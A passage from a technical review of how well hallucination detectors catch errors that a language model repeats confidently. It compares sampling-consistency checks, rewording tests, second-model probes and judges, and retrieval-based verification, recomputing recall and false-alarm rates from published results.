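The counts also bound how many errors MetaQA caught that SelfCheckGPT's repeated sampling missed. On TruthfulQA, MetaQA flagged 68 errors and SelfCheckGPT flagged 32. Even if all 32 were among the 68, the other 36 came from the 116 that SelfCheckGPT missed. MetaQA therefore caught between 36 and 68 of those 116, or 31% to 59%. On HotpotQA, it caught at least 20 of the 92 errors that SelfCheckGPT missed (22%).

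This is recall on errors that SelfCheckGPT missed, which is not the same as recall on confident errors, because SelfCheckGPT can miss an error that most samples support even if several don't. The temperature is a more serious problem. Yang and colleagues state that they ran all models at 0.1 in all experiments, although they also mention that SelfCheckGPT did best at 0.5 in preliminary tests. At 0.1, a model that would choose between two one-token answers 60:40 at temperature 1 picks the more probable one 98% of the time, so repeated samples show almost none of the variation that SelfCheckGPT is designed to detect. Some of the 116 missed errors may therefore be ordinary errors that would vary between samples at a normal temperature.

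Yang and colleagues report no separate results for errors that the model repeats. Their closest evidence is a legal question to which ChatGPT gave mostly the same wrong answer each time. SelfCheckGPT gave the answer a risk score of 0.1, while MetaQA gave it 1.0, meaning that the model contradicted its own answer in every query. So a model can produce a false statement almost every time and still reject it when asked to judge it. But this is a single example chosen to motivate the method, so it can't show how often this happens.

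Among the six largest TruthfulQA categories, MetaQA did best on law and on questions that invite confusion between similar things. In the confusion category, it detected up to 43% of errors, with 70% of its flags correct. TruthfulQA also has a misconceptions category, where a model is most likely to have learned the false claim from many sources. MetaQA beat SelfCheckGPT there too, but Yang and colleagues do not single out that category as a strength.

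An earlier relation test, *SAC³* (2023), cross-checks samples from the target model and a second model. According to Tan and colleagues, the paper acknowledged that checking whether samples agree fails to catch errors the model repeats, but it did not measure how much worse detection is on those errors.

### Does the error depend on the wording?

A relation test should work when an error depends on how the question is asked, and fail when the model holds a false belief that shapes all its answers on the subject. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues checked whether the same questions produced confident errors under different preambles. They wanted to know whether these errors were a distinct group or just noise, but their results are also evidence on the first case.

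They measured overlap with the Jaccard similarity, the number of questions in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If two preambles each cause 100 confident errors and 40 questions are common to both, the union contains 160 and the similarity is 25%. For comparison, they drew random sets of errors of the same sizes 10,000 times. The ranges cover six models, with results averaged over pairs from seven preamble types:

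| Questions | Score that defines "confident" | Overlap of confident errors | Overlap of random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Semantic entropy | 13–27% | 4–10% |
| Natural Questions | First-token probability | 26–41% | 5–14% |
| TriviaQA | Semantic entropy | 15–26% | 3–7% |
| TriviaQA | First-token probability | 25–37% | 3–8% |

Confident errors recur on the same questions far more than random errors do, so they aren't noise. But errors with the lowest first-token probabilities also recur more than random errors, at least for the one pair of preambles on which Simhi and colleagues tested them. In Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, the overlap between the two preambles was 23% for these errors and 28% for the confident ones. Much of the excess over random errors may arise because a model's certainty about a question changes little from one preamble to the next.

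The overlap is also well below 100%, which is more encouraging for relation tests. A second comparison helps show what happens to the errors that don't recur. It uses the same two preambles, one written as a student's request for help and the other as a story about two students in a test. When Simhi and colleagues kept only the questions that the model got wrong under both, the overlap for Mistral-7B on TriviaQA rose from 28% to 52%.

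Suppose each preamble causes 100 confident errors. An overlap of 28% means that 44 questions are common to both and the union contains 156. Dropping the questions that went wrong under only one preamble leaves the 44 in place, so for the overlap to reach 52%, the union must shrink to about 85. The 71 questions that drop out are split between the two preambles. Of every 100 confident errors under one preamble, then:

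- 44 are confident errors under the other preamble as well;
- about 36 are not errors under the other preamble;
- about 20 are still errors, but no longer confident ones.

Changing the preamble and comparing the two answers would expose the 36. It would also expose any of the others for which the model switched to a different wrong answer. The same calculation for the other models and for Natural Questions gives a share that disappears of between about a quarter and a half. These estimates assume equal numbers of confident errors under each preamble, and some errors may seem to disappear only because the researchers filtered out doubtful cases.

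Changing the preamble would cause relatively few false alarms. Mistral got 5% to 6% of these TriviaQA questions wrong under either type of preamble, so at most about 7% of its correct answers could turn into errors when the preamble changed.

More rewordings would expose more errors, but each would add less than the one before. If each new preamble independently exposed 36% of confident errors, three would expose 74%. But the same questions tend to go wrong under several preambles, so errors that survive the first change are probably more likely than average to survive the next.

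However, none of this tests consistent false beliefs, because the knowledge test in *HACK* excludes such errors. For every error in the set, at least one prompt brings out the right answer, so a relation test that included that prompt would expose nearly all of the errors. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi and colleagues say the filter is meant to remove cases where the model takes a wrong answer to be the true one.

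The estimates therefore can't be applied to Tan and colleagues' self-consistent errors, which the model gives 16 times in a row to a plain question. Some of those errors will also depend on wording. For example, a model may answer "politician" by default for an obscure person but give the right occupation when asked another way. Others will be misconceptions that the model repeats however the question is worded. A fairly simple experiment could measure the proportions. Researchers would collect errors that the model repeats in all 16 answers, then ask the same model reworded and logically linked questions. Doing the same for unanimous correct answers would give the false-alarm rate. Neither Tan and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues ran this experiment.

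### Different reasoning behind the same answer

A reasoning model writes out the steps that lead to its answer, so its output includes some related claims even without follow-up questions. If five samples reach the same answer through steps that contradict one another, at least some of those steps are false.

Wang and colleagues based a detector called RACE on this idea. In their example, a question asks which city is home to the headquarters of the multinational company founded by Robert Smith. Three of four outputs from a small DeepSeek model answer New York. One connects Smith with the advertising firm Ogilvy, another with the brokerage Smith Barney, and the third mentions Procter & Gamble before naming a "Smith & Nance". The model repeats the city without consistently identifying the company.

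RACE uses one main output and five samples. A small language model first condenses each chain of reasoning into the steps that lead to the answer. RACE then adds four scores with equal weight:

- how strongly the sampled reasoning contradicts the main reasoning;
- how much the final answers vary, using a refinement of semantic entropy;
- how poorly the main reasoning predicts the sampled answers;
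- how many of the names and other entities in the original reasoning are missing from the condensed version, as a sign of speculation.

For the contradiction score, an entailment model estimates the probability that each sample contradicts each step of the main reasoning. RACE averages these probabilities over the samples and weights each step by its importance to the answer. If three steps have weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and average contradiction probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2, the score is 0.02 + 0.40 + 0.06 = 0.48. Because a model can reach a correct answer in several valid ways, a sample that differs from the main reasoning without contradicting it should add little to the score.

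When all the final answers agree, the answer score is at or near zero, but the other three scores can still vary, so RACE can rank answers that semantic entropy leaves tied. Wang and colleagues report results only for all errors together, which doesn't show whether RACE ranks the wrong answers in this group as riskier. Even in their example, one of the four outputs answers Washington, so comparing the answers alone would already give some warning.

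On the pooled errors, RACE did better than the answer score alone for all seven reasoning models. Its AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.77 to 0.81, compared with 0.74 to 0.78 for the answer score. Wang and colleagues also tested five of the models with one component removed at a time. AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.03 without the contradiction score and by 0.002 to 0.022 without the answer score. This suggests that the contradiction score already contains most of the information in the answer score, as expected, because reasoning that leads to different answers will usually contradict itself.

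So the contradiction score may help mainly with errors where the answers vary. At best, the whole gain of 0.03 would come from errors that the model repeats. If those made up 30% of all errors, their AUROC would rise by 0.10, for example from 0.50 to 0.60. At worst, it wouldn't rise at all.

Condensing the reasoning was essential. When Wang and colleagues compared the uncondensed reasoning, the contradiction score alone had an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.66 on HotpotQA. Reasoning models try out and discard many ideas even on questions they get right, so contradictions between full transcripts are a poor sign of a wrong answer.

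## Does a second model catch the errors the first one repeats?

A second model can expose an error only if it doesn't make the same one. If two models both answer that concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off hydrogen, comparing them makes the wrong answer look more likely to be correct. Second-model methods therefore depend on different models repeating different errors.

### How often two models share an error

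To support the premise, Tan and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-70B consistently makes the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B makes a self-consistent error. Llama doesn't necessarily know the answers to the other questions, though. It may repeat a different wrong answer, or give several answers that include Qwen's, so recall may be lower than the roughly 90% this figure seems to allow.

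*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures partial overlap between two models' wrong answers. It takes five samples from each model and forms all 25 pairings, then divides the number in which both models give the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one is wrong. If one model gives a wrong answer all five times and the other gives the same wrong answer three times and the right answer twice, the overlap is 15/25, or 60%. Under an all-or-nothing rule like Tan and colleagues', it would be zero.

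A low overlap can also mean simply that the second model is better. The share of the first model's errors that the second one makes too is

P(second is wrong, given that the first is) × P(same wrong answer, given that both are wrong).

If Llama were wrong on 16% of these questions and gave Qwen's answer in 60% of those cases, the two models would share a wrong answer on 9.6% of the questions. So the figure is compatible with a strong tendency to make the same mistake when both fail.

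A rate of 60% is realistic, at least for multiple-choice questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 exam questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, against 33% for random choices. More accurate models shared wrong answers more often, and the paper's regression gives a rate of about 74% for two models that are each one standard deviation above average in accuracy. Coming from the same company adds only two percentage points. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the average rate was 42%, against 13% by chance, and coming from the same company mattered more.

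*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even higher rate, with models that failed a question choosing the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

Multiple-choice questions probably exaggerate how often models make the same mistake, because they offer few wrong options and some are designed to be tempting. These studies also count all errors, confident or not. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) looked specifically at high-agreement errors on graduate-level science questions with four options. GPT-4.1 models and two smaller Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than a chance baseline predicted. Ding calls this comparison exploratory.

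*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, but these were errors in probability forecasts. Such errors correlate even when the models share no misconception, because every forecast is compared with the same outcome. For example, two models that always forecast 50% would have perfectly correlated errors.

For short open-ended answers, the best evidence on models of similar size comes from Simhi and colleagues. They took questions that both models in a pair could answer and compared which ones each got wrong under a different preamble. The Jaccard similarity between the two sets of errors was 0.09 to 0.16. If both models make the same number of errors, 17% to 28% of one model's errors are on questions the other also gets wrong. Independent errors at the published rates would give a similarity of only about 0.02 to 0.07,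 so the overlap is small but well above chance. These figures include all errors the models made despite knowing the answer, not only the confident ones, and the two models may have given different wrong answers to the same question.

Most self-consistent errors probably fall on questions that the model can't answer, where a second model is less helpful. Simhi and colleagues report that the sets of questions two models can answer have a similarity of about 0.82 on TriviaQA and 0.64 on Natural Questions. If these are Jaccard values too, a second model of similar size is consistently right on only about 19% and 10%, respectively, of the questions that the first can't answer consistently. It could still expose an error by giving a different wrong answer, but it would rarely supply the right one.

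### A probe on the second model's activations

Tan and colleagues' cross-model probe doesn't require the second model, the verifier, to answer anything. The verifier reads the question together with the first model's answer, and a small network trained on its activations estimates the risk that the answer is wrong. The method then combines this estimate, s_V, with the estimate from a probe on the first model's own activations, s_M:

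score = (1 − λ)·s_M + λ·s_V.

With λ = 0, only the first model's activations count, and with λ = 1, only the verifier's. Tan and colleagues chose λ on validation data, in steps of 0.05. The table gives the AUROC on self-consistent errors for the first model's probe alone and then for the combination:

| Model → verifier | SciQ, trained on SciQ | TriviaQA, trained on TriviaQA | SciQ, trained on TriviaQA | TriviaQA, trained on SciQ |
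|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B → Qwen2.5-14B | 0.79 / 0.87 | 0.79 / 0.85 | 0.73 / 0.83 | 0.74 / 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Qwen2.5-14B | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.86 / 0.91 | 0.75 / 0.82 | 0.77 / 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5-14B → Llama-3.1-70B | 0.75 / 0.81 | 0.85 / 0.93 | 0.74 / 0.79 | 0.79 / 0.88 |
| Mistral-12B → Qwen2.5-14B | 0.77 / 0.85 | 0.82 / 0.85 | 0.78 / 0.85 | 0.69 / 0.79 |

The verifier helped in every case. Mean AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.86 when training and test questions came from the same set, and from 0.75 to 0.83 when they didn't. On varying errors, it rose only from 0.91 to 0.94 within the same set, so the verifier helps most where the first model's own signals are weakest.

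If we again assume that scores are normally distributed, adding a verifier raises estimated recall on self-consistent errors at a 5% false-alarm rate from 34% to 46% within a question set and from 24% to 38% across sets. The detector would still miss more than half of these errors.

Some of the gain may not come from using a second model. Averaging two noisy probes can raise AUROC just by cancelling noise, and two probes on different layers of the first model might do the same. Tan and colleagues don't report that control. The highest figure, 0.93, also comes from the only pairing in which the verifier had graded the answers.

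### Independence or strength

Tan and colleagues also checked Qwen2.5-7B's answers on SciQ with four other verifiers. The model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825 on self-consistent errors.

| Verifier | Family | Chosen λ | Verifier's probe alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Same | 0.25 | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Different | 0.50 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Different | 0.85 | 0.874 | 0.879 |
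| Qwen2.5-72B | Same | 1.00 | 0.869 | 0.869 |

The results from the small verifiers support the independence explanation. Neither verifier beat the first model's probe on its own, but combining a verifier's score with the probe's beat either score alone. The gain was larger with the verifier from a different model family, which also did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model in the main comparison (0.845 against 0.840). These differences are small and come from one model on one question set.

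Most of the gain from the large verifiers comes from their being stronger models. Llama-3.1-70B's probe alone reached 0.874, and adding the first model's probe raised this by only 0.005. For Qwen2.5-72B, the chosen λ was 1.00, so the first model's signal added nothing. An operator who can run a 72-billion-parameter model on every answer could instead use it to answer the questions. The larger model would still make confident errors of its own, and there may be no stronger model to catch them.

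In the main comparison, Mistral-12B comes closest to being checked by a peer. Its verifier, Qwen2.5-14B, is only slightly larger and comes from a different company. The mean gains of 0.06 and 0.08 are about the same as those for the other models. This is encouraging, but models of similar size don't necessarily have similar knowledge of science and trivia.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested the same issue with a method that needs no training. The verifier reads the first model's answer, and the score, cross-model perplexity, measures how improbable it finds the words:

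exp(−average of ln p over the answer's tokens),

where p is the probability the verifier assigns to each token. If the verifier gives the two tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4, the score is 5. At 0.9 and 0.8, it is about 1.2. In one example, Llama-3-8B confidently dates the United States' entry into the Second World War to 1942, and Qwen2.5-7B assigns that year a low probability.

On the exam questions in MMLU, mean AUROC was 0.73 with a second model, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own entropy. Both figures cover all errors. Gorbett and Jana found almost no correlation (0.11) between AUROC and the difference in accuracy between the two models, and infer that a different architecture matters more than a stronger verifier. But with at most 15 pairs of models, the data are compatible with a substantial correlation. In their most striking example with models of equal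 size, Qwen-7B checked OLMo-7B with an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.50 for OLMo's own entropy. But Qwen was clearly the stronger model, answering 72% of the questions correctly compared with OLMo's 56%.

On TriviaQA without supporting text, using a verifier from a different model family gave no advantage. For answers from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, cross-model perplexity had an AUROC of 0.94 with Llama-3-8B as verifier and 0.74 with Qwen-7B, compared with 0.85 for the first model's own perplexity. Llama-3-8B was the more accurate verifier, which may explain part of the gap. Models in the same family may also phrase answers similarly, so a verifier from another family could assign a low probability to a correct answer just because of its wording. Gorbett and Jana accept that a stronger verifier helps on open-ended questions like these.

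No experiment here compares verifiers from the first model's family with verifiers from other families that are equally accurate on the test questions, so we can't separate the effect of a verifier's independence from the effect of its strength.

### When the second model is never consulted

A verifier can also answer the question itself. Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, drew ten answers from each model and used an entailment model to measure how well the two sets agreed. They first trained a neural network on agreement among the first model's samples alone to estimate the best result any method of this type could achieve, and found that existing methods were already close to it. Adding the second model's answers raised that estimate, even when the second model was the weaker one. With Llama-3-70B as verifier, the largest gains in AUROC averaged 0.07 to 0.10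 across three question sets, measured over all errors together.

To save computation, Xue and colleagues then proposed a procedure that calls the verifier only when the first model's samples show a middling level of disagreement:

1. If disagreement is below a lower threshold, accept the answer.
2. If it is above an upper threshold, flag the answer.
3. Otherwise, sample the verifier and compare the two sets of answers.

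A self-consistent error normally stops at step 1, so the verifier never checks it. This is a sensible way to save money on a typical mix of errors, but it misses the very errors that a second model is supposed to catch. Xue and colleagues' simpler score avoids this problem. It is a weighted average of disagreement within the first model's samples and disagreement between the two models, so when the first model's samples all agree, the score depends entirely on the comparison with the second model.

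### Judge models

In *DECK*, each of the three answering models also acted as a judge, rating its own answers and those of the other two. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered none of the questions, rated all of them. The table gives AUROCs on all errors, with a model's ratings of its own answers in italics:

| Questions | Answering model | Llama-3-8B as judge | GPT-4o as judge | Gemini-2.5-Flash as judge | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge |
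|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama-3-8B | *0.67* | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA | GPT-4o | 0.59 | *0.57* | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| TriviaQA | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.57 | 0.57 | *0.54* | 0.63 |
| HaluEval | Llama-3-8B | *0.57* | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| HaluEval | GPT-4o | 0.52 | *0.58* | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| HaluEval | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.51 | 0.54 | *0.51* | 0.53 |
| PopQA | Llama-3-8B | *0.62* | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
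| PopQA | GPT-4o | 0.74 | *0.64* | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| PopQA | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.64 | 0.70 | *0.54* | 0.73 |
| SelfAware | Llama-3-8B | *0.46* | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| SelfAware | GPT-4o | 0.41 | *0.47* | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| SelfAware | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.45 | 0.52 | *0.50* | 0.53 |

Claude did better than the answering model's own ratings in 11 of the 12 rows, though sometimes by very little. The models' relative strength seems to matter on TriviaQA, where all three outside judges did well on Llama's answers and none did well on GPT-4o's or Gemini's. But on PopQA, Llama-3-8B was the best judge of GPT-4o's answers, although it got only 38% of the questions right, against GPT-4o's 70%. Perhaps it gave low ratings to answers about obscure subjects, which are more often wrong. Such ratings would mostly catch errors on questions where GPT-4o's answers vary.

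*DECK* does not report the judges' recall on Entrenched errors, which a model repeats with high confidence, but its other figures let us calculate it for Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA. The GPT-4o judge disagreed with the agreement score on 47 errors and with the token-level score on 50, and the paper lists the main cells where these disagreements fall. Neither score flags anything in the Entrenched cell, so each disagreement there is an error that only the judge flagged.

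| Cell | Wrong answers | Flagged by the GPT-4o judge | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | 23 | 16 | 70% |
| Entrenched | 35 | 4 | 11% |
| Confabulation | 119 | 100 | 84% |
| Knotted | 28 | 17 | 61% |
| All | 205 | 137 | 67% |

The judge caught two thirds of all errors but only about 11% of the Entrenched ones. Its threshold was set at the highest Youden's J and its AUROC was 0.844, so these counts imply a false-alarm rate of at most about 23% over all correct answers. The rate among confident correct answers is unknown. If it was also around 11%, the judge did no better than chance on Entrenched errors.

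With only 35 errors, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 27%. The measured recall may also be too low because *DECK* grades answers by string matching, which can mark a reworded correct answer as an error. A good judge should accept that answer, but doing so would count as a miss. If 15 of the 35 supposed errors were correct answers, the judge would have caught 4 of 20 real errors, or 20%.

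Shared errors are another likely cause. When Kim and colleagues used each model's answers as the answer key to grade other models, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked wrong answers as correct when it had given the same ones. The effect was strongest when the judge and the graded model came from the same company or family.

Three other settings in *DECK* allow rougher estimates:

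- On HaluEval, where GPT-4o was the best judge of its own answers, it flagged at most 6 of at least 174 Entrenched errors, or about 3%.
- On PopQA, the GPT-4o judge flagged about 21 of Llama-3-8B's Entrenched errors. The total isn't published, but the other counts put recall at 12% or more, and it could be much higher.
- On SelfAware's unanswerable questions, Claude flagged about 20 of the 453 answers that GPT-4o should not have given, or 4%. These aren't all confident errors, because the agreement score was the same for every answer in this set.

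These recalls are much lower than the 46% estimated for the cross-model probe, but the errors differ. The errors Tan and colleagues studied only had to repeat, while an Entrenched error has also passed a token-level check, which on TriviaQA was Llama's own P(True) score. The probe also learned from labelled examples, whereas the judges gave ratings without training on the task. Gorbett and Jana likewise found, on maths problems, that asking a verifier directly whether an answer was correct was far less informative than measuring the probability it assigned to the answer's words. A judge's activations or token probabilities may therefore still contain signs of an error that its rating misses.

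## How much does checking against retrieved documents recover?

A judge model without documents can only compare an answer with what it learned in training. Retrieval verification brings in text from outside the model, in four steps:

1. Extract the claim to check, such as "concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off hydrogen".
2. Turn it into a search query.
3. Fetch documents from a search engine or database.
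4. Have a verifier, usually a language model or an entailment model, decide whether the documents support the claim, contradict it or do neither.

Each step can go wrong. A search for the hydrogen claim will probably bring up school experiments in which the acid gives off hydrogen because it is reacting with zinc, and a verifier that doesn't account for the zinc could count these as support. A search for the original question is more likely to find a page about hydrogen chloride fumes. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses only the question as its search query.

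### Recall as a product

Let E mean that the search fetches evidence contradicting the wrong answer, and F that the verifier flags the answer. For a set of confident errors,

recall = P(E) × P(F | E) + P(not E) × P(F | not E).

Suppose the search fetches contradicting evidence for 70 of 100 confident errors, and the verifier flags 80% of those, or 56 errors. If the system flags an answer only when it finds a contradiction, it catches almost none of the other 30, so recall stays at about 56%.

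The system could also flag every answer for which it finds no support. Suppose that, among the other 30 errors, the search finds nothing relevant for 20 and finds pages that repeat the error for 10. Recall then rises to at least 76%. But this rule also flags every correct answer that the search can't support. That might be 2% of correct answers about famous people and 30% of those about minor medieval bishops, so most of the extra false alarms would be correct answers about obscure subjects.

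False alarms are a problem even in a narrow field with good documents. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) audited 606 flags on a system's answers. Of these, 284 were true hallucinations (a precision of 47%), 235 were mistakes by the verifier, and 87 came from differences between sources or between versions of a guideline. Recall can't be calculated from these counts. Most of the true hallucinations were near misses, such as a slightly wrong numerical threshold, which is easy for a verifier to mistake for the correct one.

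### Why repetition needn't matter, and when it does

Neither factor in the first term depends directly on how often the model repeats its answer. For example, a chemistry page contains "hydrogen chloride" whether the model outputs "hydrogen" once or sixteen times. This is the main reason to expect retrieval to catch errors that sampling agreement misses.

The reason a model repeats an error can still affect both factors. If it learned a misconception from web pages, a search may return the same pages, which lowers P(E) and supplies false support. But a model that calls every obscure person a politician by default didn't learn this from pages about those people, so any accurate biography would expose the error. Retrieval should therefore work better on default answers than on popular misconceptions, as long as a biography exists.

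The second problem is that a verifier may rely on its own knowledge instead of the page, which lowers P(F | E). This risk is greatest when the verifier is the model that made the error. *URAG* (2026), a benchmark of systems that fetch documents before answering, split health questions by whether the model could answer them without documents. Retrieval improved accuracy on the questions the model couldn't answer alone, but two of the methods, RAPTOR and RE-PLUG, relied less on the documents and more on the model's own knowledge, and were less accurate on those questions. Those questions include every confident error but also errors where the model's answers vary, so the results don't show how much a confident model relies on its own knowledge when a page contradicts it.

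A verifier can also rely too heavily on a misleading page. In an example from *LODESTAR* (2026), a model answered one question from ten different passages. Its entropy was lowest, at 0.0013, on a misleading passage that led it to a wrong answer, compared with 0.0021 on a passage that supported the right answer. The gap is tiny, but a rule that keeps the lowest-entropy answer would choose the wrong one.

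### Missing evidence or a wrong verdict

*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) separates the two factors for claims from three fact-checking datasets. The same type of system worked first with a store of selected evidence and then with full document collections:

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Selected evidence | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| Reference evidence did not reach the verifier | 2 | 68 |
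| Verifier had complete evidence but misjudged the claim | 56 | 20 |
| Operational failure | 4 | 2 |
| All errors | 62 | 90 |

Misjudgements made up 90% of the errors with selected evidence, but with full collections 76% of the errors were failures to deliver the evidence. A test that supplies the right passage therefore measures only P(F | E) and will overstate the recall of a system that has to search. The two columns aren't perfectly comparable, because the criterion for complete evidence changes between them for one dataset. The errors counted here are all of the fact-checker's wrong verdicts, including rejections of true claims, so the proportions may not hold for confident errors.

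Retrieval was again the largest source of errors in *R2VC* (2026), another fact-checking system. The most common retrieval failure was fetching a page about the wrong entity. These failures also led to the most overconfident errors, because the verifier found a good match between the claim and passages about something else. A stricter confidence threshold for the verifier would therefore remove few of them.

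### Document checks on errors repeated five times

The main comparisons of detectors leave out retrieval. Tan and colleagues tested four types of detector on self-consistent errors, and Li and colleagues compared 16 detectors, but none of these fetches documents. No published evaluation appears to have collected a model's confident errors on short factual questions answered from memory and measured how many a fresh search catches.

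*When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (Julka, 2026) gives the nearest figures, but its system fetches documents before it answers. GPT-4o-mini answered questions from six biomedical, clinical and general-knowledge test sets, five times each at temperature 1. Julka calls a wrong answer a silent error if all five samples have the same meaning and a second measure of variation is also at its minimum. When the system fetched passages by their similarity to the question, 59% of its 280 errors were silent. When it also followed links in a knowledge graph, a network of entities and relations built from the passages, 42% of its 339 errors were silent.

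One example is a question about which pharaoh is honoured by the temple in front of the Osireion, an ancient Egyptian monument. The reference answer is Seti I, but the system found material on Ramesses II, whose temple is nearby, and answered "Ramesses II" all five times. The five answers agreed perfectly, but the fetched passages contradicted them.

Julka applied two checks to the 141 silent errors from the graph system. The first used an entailment model to compare the answer with each retrieved passage, and flagged the answer if more passages contradicted it than supported it. An answer therefore passed if all the passages were neutral. The second measured whether the graph connected the question to the answer, and a missing result also counted as a flag.

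| Check | Silent errors flagged | Recall on silent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Passages contradict the answer | 67 of 141 | 48% |
| Graph support is weak or missing | 127 of 141 | 90% |
| At least one of the two | 134 of 141 | 95% |

The 95% is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate on correct answers that the model also repeats. On PubMedQA, whose questions have yes-or-no answers, the graph check had no entity to look for, so it flagged every answer, right or wrong. PubMedQA accounts for about 18 of the 141 silent errors.

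Julka's rule for accepting answers gives a rough lower bound on the false alarms. The rule accepts an answer only if its samples vary less than is typical for its test set and neither check flags it. About half of the 1,117 answers, or 558, should meet the first condition, but the rule accepted only 86, of which 79 were correct. Even if all 339 wrong answers were among the 558, the other 219 would be correct, so the two checks must have flagged at least 140 of those, or 64%. A recall of 95% is much less impressive when the checks also flag so many correct answers.

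The passage check alone is closer to ordinary retrieval verification, and its recall was 48%, plus or minus about 8 points. Its false-alarm rate on repeated answers isn't known, but it often ranked answers poorly. On the clinical questions, 74% of answers got exactly the neutral score, and the AUROC over all errors was at chance. On PubMedQA, the AUROC was 0.60, and replacing the entailment model with GPT-4o-mini raised it only to 0.63.

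The retrieved passages can also support a wrong answer. In a case about the Baltic Cup, a football tournament, both checks gave the wrong answer the lowest possible risk, and the samples hardly varied. The system had retrieved facts that were wrong but consistent with each other, and every check compared the answer with those facts.

The 48% could be too low or too high for ordinary retrieval verification. It could be too low because the check used only the passages that the system had already fetched to write its answer, and a separate search might find a page that the first one missed. It could be too high because the model may have made some of these errors by misreading passages that contain the right answer. Those errors are relatively easy to catch by rereading the passages, and a model that answers from memory doesn't make them.

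### Deciding when to search

To save time and money, some systems search only when confidence is low. In Badshah and colleagues' system, a judge model first rates an answer from its own memory, without searching. If the judge's confidence is high enough, the system accepts its verdict. Otherwise the system searches the web, and the judge rates the answer again with the results in its prompt. If the judge's confidence is still too low, the system gives no verdict.

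The system searches for documents when the judge is uncertain, even if the model that answered was confident. But if the judge is confident in the same wrong answer, the system accepts it without checking a document. With Qwen3-14B as judge and a target error rate of 20%, about 45% of TriviaQA verdicts needed no search.

Badshah and colleagues set the thresholds so that, with high probability, the share of wrong verdicts among all accepted verdicts does not exceed the target. If the system accepts 850 verdicts, a 20% target allows 170 wrong ones, and in all 170 the judge could have rated a confidently wrong answer as correct.

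*Unanimously Wrong* (2026) takes the opposite approach, for medical questions that several candidate answers settle by vote. It searches for counter-evidence only when the vote is unanimous:

1. The model writes queries designed to support other answers or contradict the consensus.
2. The system fetches documents for those queries.
3. Every candidate answers again with the documents in view, under an instruction that permits a change of mind but doesn't demand one.

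Searching for contradictions should raise P(E), especially if an ordinary query would return pages that repeat the misconception. It could also raise false alarms, because a thorough search can find contradicting pages for many true claims. Unanimous correct answers have to be tested the same way to see whether the gain is worth the extra false alarms.

### When search also supplies the labels

To score a detector on long answers, researchers need to know which claims are false, and there is usually no reference answer for each claim. Many use a language model with web search to decide. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) uses Claude 4 Sonnet, which picks out names, dates, citations and similar details in a model's answer, searches the web for each one, and labels it "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information".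 Obeso and colleagues count a detail with either of the last two labels as hallucinated.

Their labels therefore follow the rule that flags an answer when no support is found. The prompt also requires the annotator to choose "Insufficient Information" for an obscure claim that it can't confirm from its own knowledge or the sources. A true but little-known date can thus be labeled a hallucination, and a detector that flags obscure details will get credit for catching it.

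To test the labels, Obeso and colleagues had a model rephrase Wikipedia passages and inserted 904 factual errors. The annotator found 729 of the errors, a recall of 80.6%, and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. It correctly labelled every inserted error it selected for checking, so all 175 misses were errors it hadn't selected. For long answers, the recall formula therefore needs another factor for the probability that the system extracts the false claim.

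This also directly measures retrieval verification, and 81% recall at a 16% false alarm rate is a good result. But these errors are about as easy as possible to catch by searching, because the contradicting page is on Wikipedia and the errors weren't selected for being ones that models or websites repeat. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that natural hallucinations are probably harder to verify.

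If researchers used such labels to score a retrieval verifier, the detector and the labels would share mistakes. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 claims are false, and the labels mark 80% of the false claims and 16% of the true ones as hallucinated. That makes 160 + 128 = 288 apparent errors. Now compare a verifier that uses the same search and makes exactly the same mistakes with a probe that flags 60% of false claims and 10% of true ones, independently of the labels:

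| Detector | True recall | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier with the same mistakes as the labels | 80% | 100% |
| Probe with unrelated mistakes | 60% | 38% |

The probe flags 96 of the 160 real errors and about 13 of the 128 spurious ones, for a total of about 109 out of 288. The gap grows from its true value of 20 points to 62 points.

Labeling can also remove the hardest confident errors from the test. If web pages repeat a misconception, the annotator may mark an answer that states it as supported, and the answer then counts as correct. A verifier that accepts the answer loses no recall, and if a probe flags it, that counts as a false alarm.

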